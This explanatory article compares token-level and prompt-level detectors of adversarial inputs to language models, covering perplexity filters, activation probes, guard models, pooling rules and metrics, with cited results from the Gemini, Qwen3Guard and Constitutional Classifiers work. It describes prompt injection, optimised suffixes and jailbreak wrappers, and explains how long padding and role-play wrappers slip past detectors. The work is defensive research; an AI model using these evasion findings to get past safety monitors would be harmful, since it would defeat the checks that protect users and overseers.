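# Token-level and prompt-level detection of adversarial inputs to language models

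## What is the difference between judging a whole prompt and scoring each token?

Adversarial inputs are texts designed to make a language model, the system behind a chatbot or AI assistant, misbehave. A detector is a program that checks input text for signs of such an attempt. A prompt-level detector returns one score or verdict for the whole input, while a token-level detector returns a score for every token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads as single units.

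In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a 2,000-token web page of hotel reviews. Somebody has planted a sentence at tokens 1,241 to 1,260 telling the assistant to send every reader to a certain website. A prompt-level detector might return a score of 0.93 for the whole page, on a scale from 0 to 1, or just the label "injected". A token-level detector returns 2,000 scores, one for each token. These might be 0.02 or 0.05 for nearly all of the reviews, and 0.8 or more from token 1,243 to token 1,267. The high scores start two tokens late and run seven tokens into the next review, but they show roughly where the planted sentence is.

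An application that has only a verdict on the whole text can either refuse the page or risk processing it. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that refusal amounts to a denial of service, because the user's task still fails. If a detector locates the suspect tokens, the application can remove them and let the model summarise the rest, a step called sanitisation. Their detector, Rennervate, uses a small classifier to decide whether each token belongs to an injected instruction, then a second function to combine those decisions into a verdict on the text. A token-level detector can therefore also produce a verdict by pooling its scores, for example by taking their mean or maximum, but the token scores can't be recovered from a single score for the whole text.

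### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Common words are usually single tokens, while rare words are split into several. In an example vocabulary from *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course at Columbia University, "undoubtedly" is one token and the misspelling "beeaaaach" is several.

A language model of the usual kind works from left to right. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, in the light of the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully": blue, green or clear are likely, refrigerator is not. Surprisal puts a number on this. For the token $x_i$ it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

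$$s_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

If each word in "is so beautifully refrigerator" is one token, and a model gives the four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 10 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The mean is 4 bits, so the perplexity is $2^4 = 16$, which corresponds to a choice among 16 equally likely tokens at every step. (Any base gives the same perplexity, as long as the logarithm and the exponential share it.) If the last word were "clear", with a probability of 1/4, its surprisal would be 2 bits, the mean would be 2 bits and the perplexity would be 4.

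A reader can tell from the figure 16 that something in the phrase is odd, and from the list 1, 2, 3, 10 which word it is. A prompt-level detector can use perplexity as its score, and a token-level detector can start from surprisal. High surprisal alone is weak evidence, though, because a surprising token may just be a rare word in normal text, as *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes. Instead of surprisal, Rennervate uses the model's attention, the weights with which the model draws on each input token as it writes its answer.

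### Three kinds of attack

An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to make a model comply. The search replaces tokens over many rounds and keeps the replacements that make a compliant answer more probable, whether or not the string means anything. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, dates from 2023, and researchers still use it as a standard test. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) ran 150 steps of it against Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and got harmful answers to 28% of 50 test requests.

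A jailbreak wrapper is fluent, ordinary language, such as a role-play scenario, that a user places around a harmful request to get it answered. *SoK* (2024), a survey of prompt hacking, notes that many regular prompts use similar sentences and words, which makes jailbreak prompts hard to tell apart from regular ones by meaning.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party, not the user, hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while doing the user's task, as in the hotel example. The instructions can look harmless by themselves. Zhong and colleagues give the example "Please print Yes", which is an attack because it appears in material the model should treat as data.

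The literature on attacks also uses the words "token-level" and "prompt-level", but there they describe how the attacker constructs the input. Najmuldeen and Mousavi sort jailbreaks this way. A token-level attack searches over individual tokens and yields optimised suffixes, while a prompt-level attack works with meaning and yields wrappers. *SoK* divides the field in the same way. Here the two terms always describe detectors, so a prompt-level detector may well catch a token-level attack, for instance by the perplexity of the whole input, and a token-level detector can score every word of a role-play scenario.

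### Units between the token and the prompt

Several units lie between one token and the whole prompt. A window is a run of fixed length, say ten tokens, that slides along the text. Punctuation and line breaks mark where a sentence begins and ends. A segment is a stretch of text with a coherent meaning, so it may begin or end mid-sentence or cover several sentences. A span is any unbroken run of tokens, of any length. For agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, the unit can also be a step. *DriftNet* (2026) finds the step at which an injection entered and the steps that it corrupted, but does not identify individual words.

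The amount of text judged at once changes results a good deal, even with the same judge. In *SpanGuard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect the output of an agent's tools and remove any piece that contained an instruction the user had not authorised. They varied only the size of the pieces.

| Piece judged | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Judgments per task |
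|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool output | 0.00% | 19.59% | 6.8 |
| Sentence | 21.65% | 53.61% | 114.4 |
| Segment | 2.06% | 69.07% | 36.8 |

Judging whole outputs stopped every attack but also blocked most of the legitimate work, because one bad sentence was enough to reject an entire output. Judging single sentences missed attacks instead. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding injected text, describes a plausible cause. An instruction may be split across several pieces, none of which contains enough of it to look suspicious.

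Jia and colleagues also compared segments, sentences and single words as units for locating injected text. They measured how closely the text their method found matched the text the attacker had inserted, using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Against an attacker who knew of the method, segments scored 0.92, sentences 0.83 and single words 0.81. Of the segments that contained any injected text, 72% contained nothing else, compared with 55% of the sentences, so removing a segment did less damage to the surrounding text.

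A detector that works well on whole prompts can work poorly on smaller pieces of text, so running it on those pieces is not a reliable way to get token-level detection. DataSentinel, which Jia and colleagues built on, rarely errs on whole samples, but it missed 81% of the segments containing injected text when they applied it to one segment at a time. It still missed 63% after extra training on segments.

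### Localisation and attribution

Token scores can be used for localisation, which means finding the span the attacker inserted, or for attribution, which means finding the tokens that moved a detector or model towards its output, whoever wrote them. The two kinds of score can look identical when displayed along the text.

The correct answers for attribution and localisation can differ. Zhong and colleagues report that some trained classifiers rely heavily on keywords such as "ignore". If the sentence planted among the hotel reviews contained that word, the correct attribution for such a classifier might be one token, while the correct localisation would be all 20. If the page were clean and the classifier flagged it because a guest advised others to ignore the breakfast, the correct localisation would be empty, but the attribution would still be "ignore", and an analyst would want to know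 that. Localisation is of little use for a jailbreak wrapper, because the attacker typed the whole prompt and the correct span is therefore all of it.

Jia and colleagues measured how closely the text that most influences a model's answer matches the text an attacker injected. They used three attribution methods from interpretability research to find the segments that contributed most to the attacked model's answer, and treated those segments as the injected text. Across seven attacks, their ROUGE-L overlap with the real injected text was between 0.21 and 0.78, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the researchers' own localisation method. The attributions could still be accurate. The researchers note that a model sometimes fails to carry out the injected task, which makes the scores less informative about where the injection is. A display of the text that most influenced an output should therefore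 not be presented as showing what the attacker wrote.

### How researchers measure detectors

Most measures of a prompt-level detector compare its verdicts with the truth over a test set of clean and attacked prompts.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of clean prompts that the detector flags |
| Recall | Share of attacked prompts that the detector flags (the false-negative rate is 1 minus recall) |
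| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that really are attacks |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
| AUROC | Chance that a random attacked prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counted as half |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Since AUROC isn't tied to a particular threshold, a high value doesn't guarantee that the chosen threshold will work well.

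Precision depends on how common attacks are, and they tend to be very common in test sets. Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate on 5,000 injected and 5,000 benign texts. When protecting Llama 3, it had a false-positive rate of 0.84% and a false-negative rate of 0.42%, giving a precision of about 0.99. If only one text in 1,000 contained an injection and the error rates stayed the same, 100,000 texts would produce about 100 true alarms and 839 false ones, a precision of roughly 0.11.

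For a token-level detector, researchers count tokens instead of prompts. Token-level precision is the share of flagged tokens that belong to the true span, and token-level recall is the share of the true span that the detector flagged. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both spans by the number in at least one of them. In the hotel example the true span has 20 tokens, the flagged span has 25, and they share 18:

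- Precision is 18/25 = 0.72.
- Recall is 18/20 = 0.90.
- The union holds 20 + 25 − 18 = 27 tokens, so IoU is 18/27 = 0.67.

The F1 of the same result is 0.80. F1 is never lower than IoU, so comparing one paper's F1 with another's IoU favors the first paper. Plain accuracy is misleading at the token level. A detector that flagged no tokens on the hotel page would classify 1,980 of the 2,000 tokens correctly, giving it 99% accuracy but an IoU of zero.

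Hu and colleagues reported both prompt-level and token-level results for one detector. On 107 requests with an optimised suffix and 107 without one, it classified every prompt correctly, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 1.00. It was less accurate on individual tokens, with a precision of 0.89, recall of 0.98, F1 of 0.94 and IoU of 0.88. About one in nine of the tokens it flagged belonged to the plain request rather than the suffix.

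All of this requires knowing the true span. Zhong and colleagues built their injected texts themselves, recorded the first and last character of each injection, and converted those positions into token labels with the tokeniser of each model they tested. The same sentence can therefore count as 20 tokens for one model and 23 for another. Jia and colleagues count words instead. *DriftNet* reports a mean IoU of 0.979 on 775 attacked runs, but it counts an agent's steps. A run has far fewer steps than a document has tokens, so the figure isn't comparable with the 0.88 of Hu and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues also report a Jaccard similarity, mostly between 0.9 and 1.0. It has the same formula as IoU, but it compares the vocabulary of the sanitised text with that of the clean original. On a long document with one short injection, a sanitiser that removed nothing would also score well.

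## How do many token scores become one verdict, and what gets lost?

An application usually needs a single decision about an input: let it through, block it, or pass it on for a more careful check. A token-level detector therefore has to turn its many scores into one, and the formula it uses for this is its pooling rule. Prompt-level detectors pool as well, although many of them never produce token scores that anybody could look at. Many pooling rules are weighted averages. If the token scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score for the prompt is

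$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

and the rules differ in where they put the weight.

### Averages, final tokens and verdict tokens

A perplexity filter averages the surprisal of a prompt's $n$ tokens, giving each the same weight, $1/n$. It refuses the prompt if the perplexity, which depends only on this average, is above a threshold.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. Many probes read only the activations at the last token of the prompt, which amounts to setting $w_n = 1$ and every other weight to zero. Through attention, these activations depend on all the earlier tokens, so the language model has already done some pooling. But training shaped them for predicting the next token, so they may not retain information from 500 tokens earlier.

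A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that receives a conversation and a safety policy and must begin its answer with "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The verdict depends on the probabilities of a few possible tokens at a single position. The network does all the pooling internally, with weights that vary from prompt to prompt and don't appear in the output, so an operator who wants to know which words mattered has to run a separate attribution method. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, presents a guard model that can write out its reasoning for later audits or pass its activations to small classifiers that answer in about 50 milliseconds.

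### Maximum, windows and runs

Other pooling rules need actual token scores. The maximum keeps only the highest score. A windowed mean averages the scores inside a sliding window and keeps the highest average. The longest flagged run is the largest number of tokens in a row that score above a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm if that number is high enough.

Suppose the 25 high-scoring tokens on the hotel page each score 0.8 and the other 1,975 each score 0.03. On a clean page of the same length, the token "ignore" in a guest's advice to ignore the breakfast scores 0.9, and every other token scores 0.03.

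| Pooling rule | Page with the planted sentence | Clean page with one spike |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Highest 10-token mean | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Longest run above 0.5 | 25 tokens | 1 token |

The maximum ranks the clean page as more suspicious than the attacked one. The mean ranks them correctly, but by only 0.01, so a clean page whose ordinary tokens scored 0.04 instead of 0.03 would look as suspicious as the attacked one. The windowed mean and the longest run separate the two pages easily because they depend on which tokens are next to each other, whereas shuffling all 2,000 scores would not change the mean or the maximum.

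The pooling rule also determines what an analyst can recover later if the system stores only the pooled result and its location. A mean over the whole input gives no specific location. A maximum identifies one token, a windowed mean identifies the ten tokens in its window, and a flagged run shows where the run starts and ends.

### How averaging dilutes a short string

Suppose ordinary text has a surprisal of 3 nats (natural-log units) per token, and an attacker appends a 20-token string at 9 nats per token. After a 40-token request, the mean is (40 × 3 + 20 × 9)/60 = 5.0 nats, a perplexity of 148. After 400 tokens of ordinary text, the same string gives a mean of 3.29 nats and a perplexity of 27. Without the string, the perplexity would be 20 in both cases.

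In general, if ordinary tokens average $a$ nats and a string of $m$ tokens averages $b$, then in a prompt of $N$ tokens altogether

$$\text{mean surprisal} = a + (b - a)\,\frac{m}{N}$$

The string's contribution to the average is inversely proportional to the prompt's length. With these numbers, a filter with a perplexity threshold of 50 catches the string in prompts of up to 131 tokens and misses it in longer ones. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch it in prompts of up to about 550 tokens, but the filter would also reject every clean prompt that averaged more than 3.22 nats per token.

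The same arithmetic applies to one of the first published results about perplexity filters. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) measured prompts with GPT-2, an early and small language model, and found extremely high perplexities in prompts with optimised suffixes. Longer attack prompts had lower perplexity, and the attacks fell along a downward line when perplexity was plotted against length on logarithmic axes. Averaging produces a downward slope even when the attack string stays the same. In the example above, perplexity falls from 148 at 60 tokens to 55 at 120 and 27 at 420. This calculation assumes that the string is equally surprising whatever comes before it, which can only be roughly true. Still, dividing by length probably explains at least part of the pattern, though it doesn't explain the high surprisal of the suffixes themselves.

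Windowed perplexity avoids the problem by never averaging over the whole prompt. As *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes it, the filter computes a log-likelihood for each token, groups the tokens into windows of a chosen size and averages within each window. A 10-token window inside the string has a mean of 9 nats, or a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the prompt is. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both whole-prompt and windowed filters and found that ten tokens was the best window length on average across attack strings of different lengths. Any fixed length is a compromise, because a window longer than the string dilutes it again. A 40-token window containing the whole 20-token string averages 6 nats, as does a 10-token window containing a 5-token string.

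### How the maximum multiplies false alarms

A detector that raises an alarm whenever any token exceeds a threshold has the opposite fault. Suppose that an ordinary token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, and that the tokens are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. To keep false alarms to 1% of clean 1,000-token prompts, the rate per token would have to be about one in 100,000, and a threshold that strict will miss more attacks.

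In real text, a burst of code or a foreign name raises several neighbouring scores at once, so false alarms come in clusters. This means fewer prompts get a false alarm. If false alarms always came in runs of five, the same 0.1% rate per token would affect about 18% of 1,000-token prompts, instead of the 63% expected if tokens were independent. But clustering also makes it less effective to require two high-scoring tokens in a row, which would eliminate nearly all independent false alarms but none of the runs of five.

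False alarms also multiply in windowed filters, because a long prompt has many windows and one flagged window is enough for an alarm. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) set the threshold for its 8-token window so that 99.9% of ten million windows of natural text passed, which is again a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but per window. The filter also passed 99.9% of whole prompts in a separate dataset of natural text. Independent false alarms would produce that result only if the prompts were about one window long, so the independent case is best treated as a pessimistic guide. Operators have to measure the false-positive rate on long documents directly.

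### What a final-token probe misses

Reading only the last token avoids both of these faults if the activations there still reflect what came earlier. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested whether they do when a user wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model had a SafeSwitch-style probe, which reads the last token of the prompt and activates a refusal mechanism before the model answers if it classifies the prompt as unsafe. The probes' training data contained plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, but no jailbreaks.

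Doda applied the probes to plain harmful requests from the SorryBench collection, to the same requests inside jailbreak templates from the HarmBench collection, and to XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table also includes two other readouts from the same study. One is the probe's maximum score over all tokens, and the other is a trajectory model of how the activations change along the prompt.

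| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Final token, wrapped requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Final token, harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Maximum, wrapped requests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum, harmless XSTest prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trajectory model, wrapped requests | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
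| Trajectory model, harmless XSTest prompts | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The wrapper alone lowered the final-token probes' detection rate by 8 to 31 percentage points. Unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop, since the same probes caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other collections. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged between a quarter and a third of the XSTest prompts. A bigger probe didn't reliably help. The probes first reduce the activations to 64 numbers. When Doda raised this to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo.

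Doda's explanation is that a probe that reduces thousands of activations to 64 numbers can register differences along only some directions. Doda took the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts, and calculated that between 2.4% and 3.5% of its squared length lay in directions the probe could register. For the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, which the probe had learned to detect, the share was between 9.0% and 12.6%.

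Doda then ran the probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks. Whenever token matching could locate the original request inside the wrapper, at least one of the request's tokens scored above the threshold. The highest score within the request was typically 0.998 for Llama and Mistral and 0.946 for OLMo, while the final tokens scored between 0.12 and 0.17. Doda concludes that the probes can detect the harmful content where it appears, but that the signal has weakened by the last token.

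This result is weaker than it looks. The matching found the request in only 87 of 250 misses for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo (35% to 55%), and the remaining cases may differ, for instance because the template altered the request's wording. More importantly, a high score in the middle of a prompt is little evidence of harmful content, because every harmless XSTest prompt had one too. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests. Doda trained the probes on final tokens only, so the training data included no tokens from the middle of harmless prompts. Comparing the request with equally long stretches of the wrapper around it would better test whether the scores locate the harmful part.

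The trajectory model is the more promising result. Doda compressed the activations at each token to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, two in this case, each with its own typical values. If the harmful model gives the compressed activations of a $T$-token prompt a likelihood of $H$, and the harmless model gives them a likelihood of $B$, the score is

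$$s = \frac{\log H - \log B}{T}$$

The model flagged 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the final-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo, with fewer false positives on XSTest than the probe. Doda set its threshold on the plain training prompts, so it wasn't tuned to the jailbreaks. But the formula divides by $T$, which makes the score a kind of mean, so a short request deep inside a long document should be diluted just as a short string is in a perplexity filter. Doda leaves jailbreaks of controlled length to future work and presents the model as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector.

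### Pooling over very long prompts: the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind encountered dilution on a far larger scale. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with whole code repositories, where the clean examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

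| Pooling rule | Long clean prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Learned attention weights | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted 10-token window, then maximum | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Learned attention weights, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The mean missed nearly everything. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but this only postpones the problem, because all the weights still have to add up to 1. If each token of a 20-token request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request holds 95% of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens and about 2% among 900,000. (The paper's text says that the attention probe overtriggers on long prompts, but its results show the reverse: no false alarms and a great many misses.)

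The probe that the researchers selected computes its attention weights afresh inside every 10-token window and takes the highest window score:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad S = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Text outside the window can't dilute the score of a request inside it, and a single odd token has to outweigh the nine other tokens in its window.

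Some of the false alarms come from the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts and kept it for long ones, where a maximum over many more tokens is more likely to exceed it. The rule used in training also matters. When they trained a probe with attention weights and switched to maxima afterwards, it flagged 43.97% of the long clean prompts and 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that also used maxima in training flagged 7.76% and 3.28%. This is consistent with the trouble with Doda's probes, which were trained on final tokens and then used to score all the others. Training with maxima doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because the probe with 20 maxima in the table was also trained that way.

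Better pooling solved the length problem but little else. The selected probe still missed 42.46% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. A verdict token doesn't guarantee good results on long prompts either. When the researchers asked full language models to judge the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks and the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55.41%. Kramár and colleagues say the findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

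### Classifiers that score text as it appears

Most recent token-level classifiers read a model's responses rather than its prompts. A prompt is complete before the model starts to answer, so a detector can wait for the end of it, whereas a response appears on the user's screen token by token. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore judges a prompt once, at the marker that closes the user's turn, and a response at every token. Its pooling rules are still relevant to input detection, because a detector that scores every token of a prompt encounters the same spikes and dilution.

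A streaming classifier stops the response at the first alarm, so it pools token scores by maximum whether or not its designers chose that rule. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates such systems the same way, counting a text as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time. Designers therefore try to remove isolated spikes in the scores before the classifier makes its decision.

Anthropic's system smooths the scores. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude models to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they averaged the probe's output over the last 16 tokens. In use, they replaced this window with a moving average that shifts a fixed fraction of the way towards each new score, which requires storing only one number. Kramár and colleagues used a fraction of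 one half in their own version. At that rate, one token scoring 1 after a run of zeros raises the average to 0.5, two in a row raise it to 0.75, and four raise it to 0.94.

Training such a probe raises a difficulty about labels. A label says whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph and then part ways, one harmful and one not. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each position by the probe's own suspicion:

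$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the smoothed output, $y$ the label of the exchange, $\ell$ the usual classification error and $\tau$ a constant, set to 1. A position with an output of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with an output of −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for calling the opening of a harmful exchange harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

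In the production version, an alarm from the probe sends the exchange to a larger classifier instead of blocking it outright, and the system then combines the two outputs. In a trial on live traffic between December 2025 and January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage lets the designers set a low threshold on the pooled score without refusing many harmless requests.

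Qwen3Guard uses a run rule that requires two consecutive tokens to look unsafe or controversial. Zhao and colleagues also labelled its training data token by token. They cut each unsafe response off after every token and had several language models continue it. They marked the token if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model agreed that the text up to that point was already unsafe. The first marked token and everything after it took the label of the whole response. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes another streaming monitor, trained with token-level labels on 29,000 prompt-response pairs.

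Labels like Qwen3Guard's teach a classifier only where harm begins. Each score refers to everything written so far, so a harmless closing sentence still counts as unsafe. If an analyst coloured the text by these scores, only the start of the coloured stretch would be meaningful. On the hotel page, this labelling would colour every review after the planted sentence.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a company's report on its own product, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) combine a maximum with a short run. Their English classifier raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. They rejected long runs and window averages, which score well on benchmarks but can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Such answers are rare in most test sets, so missing them barely lowers F1. In training, they gave extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side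 of the point where a response turns harmful.

Their first version also shows that a classifier can score every token without judging each one individually. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When given a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. Its token scores were closer to a single verdict on the prompt, repeated at every position. Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on matched pairs in which half of the unsafe responses turned harmful partway through, and averaged the copy with the original. The F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, or to 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other.

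A classifier that decides before the response is complete is less accurate, and it can still flag unsafe content late. The 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 81.8 on English responses, against 83.7 for the version that reads the whole response first. To measure delay, Zhao and colleagues asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in each response, because annotators agreed poorly about single tokens. The first token the classifier flagged was in the marked sentence in about 86% of 813 responses. Detection was harder when the text included a model's reasoning before its answer. In about 67% of those cases, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens. In a separate test, a system used the classifier's flags to go back and rewrite unsafe passages, which made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned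 first.

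## How can a model's surprise at each token reveal a machine-made attack string?

In ordinary text, a surprising item such as a rare name or a typing error usually stands alone among predictable words, whereas a suffix optimised by automated search tends to contain one surprising token after another. Hu and colleagues first developed this idea fully in 2023, in a detector that marks the attack string itself. They presented it in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

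### Two possible sources for each token

The method assumes that every token comes from one of two sources. The first is ordinary writing, where a language model supplies the probabilities and token $i$ has surprisal $s_i$. The second is noise, where each of the $V$ printable tokens in the vocabulary is equally likely and so has surprisal $\log V$. Real attack searches don't pick tokens uniformly, but Hu and colleagues use the uniform distribution as a simplification because the true process is too complex to model.

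The detector gives each token a label $c_i$, which is 0 for ordinary text and 1 for noise, and looks for the labels with the lowest total cost:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i \log V\big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The first sum is the negative log-probability of the text under the chosen labels. Minimizing it alone would flag every token with a surprisal above $\log V$, including isolated rare words. The second sum adds a penalty $\lambda$ wherever two neighbouring tokens have different labels, so a stretch is flagged only if its tokens are surprising enough to outweigh the penalties at its edges. The third sum adds $\mu$ for each flagged token and reflects a prior belief about how common attack tokens are. A negative $\mu$ makes flagging easier.

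The formula is easier to use after subtracting its value when every token is labelled ordinary. Each flagged token then lowers the total by $s_i - \log V - \mu$, and each change of label raises it by $\lambda$. The default settings are $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$. If we assume 50,000 equally likely noise tokens, $\log V$ is 10.8 nats, so a flagged token lowers the total by its surprisal minus 9.8.

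| Surprising text | Saving | Cost of label changes | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word at 16 nats, mid-sentence | 6.2 | 2 × 20 = 40 | No |
| Ten tokens at 13 nats, end of prompt | 32 | 1 × 20 = 20 | Yes |
| Ten tokens at 13 nats, middle of prompt | 32 | 2 × 20 = 40 | No |

The same string can therefore get a different result depending on its position. At 13 nats per token, a string must be at least 7 tokens long for the detector to flag it at the end of a prompt, and at least 13 in the middle. A string at the very start has only one edge, like a suffix. Position deserves more testing than it usually gets. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) examined successful attacks that put the optimised tokens before the request, and warns that evaluating only suffixes overlooks such attacks.

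The penalty also controls how much text the detector classifies together. If $\lambda$ is zero, it classifies each token separately. If $\lambda$ is infinitely large, all tokens in the prompt must have the same label, and the method becomes a whole-prompt perplexity filter. In this example, its threshold would be a perplexity of about 18,000, the exponential of 9.8.

The first token has no text before it, so its surprisal is usually high. Hu and colleagues found that the detector often flagged it by mistake. They set its two probabilities equal so that its surprisal has no effect, and in practice it takes the label of the second token.

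Trying every possible labelling would be hopeless, because a 60-token prompt has $2^{60}$ of them, more than a billion billion. Dynamic programming avoids this by keeping just two totals at each token: the lowest cost of any labelling that ends with an ordinary label there, and the lowest cost of any that ends with a flag. With $a_t = \log V + \mu - s_t$, both follow from the totals at the previous token:

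$$\delta_t(c) = a_t\,c + \min_{c' \in \{0,1\}}\big[\delta_{t-1}(c') + \lambda\,|c - c'|\big]$$

For the ten-token string after ordinary text, the ordinary total stays at 0. The flagged total is 16.8 after the string's first token, 13.6 after the second, −2.4 after the seventh and −12 after the tenth. If the prompt ends there, the flagged total is lower, so the detector works backwards through its stored choices to find where the run began. If a long ordinary passage follows, switching back brings the total to 8, which is higher than the total of 0 for labelling the whole prompt ordinary. The detector therefore needs the whole prompt before it can finalize the labels, but its computing time grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

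### From labels to probabilities

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how close the decision was. A second version of the method therefore gives every labelling a weight of $e^{-C}$, and a token's probability of being noise is the share of the total weight that belongs to labellings that flag it. Because each label interacts directly only with its neighbours, these probabilities can be calculated with the same pass through the text, using sums in place of minima, followed by a pass backwards.

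When the example string is at the end of a prompt, flagging exactly its ten tokens has about $e^{12}$, or 160,000, times the weight of flagging nothing. Starting the flagged run one token later has 4% of the weight of flagging all ten, so the string's first token gets a probability of about 0.96 and the later ones get nearly 1. When the string is in the middle of a prompt, each of its tokens gets a probability below 0.001. Hu and colleagues colour the text by these probabilities, so a word's colour depends partly on its neighbours.

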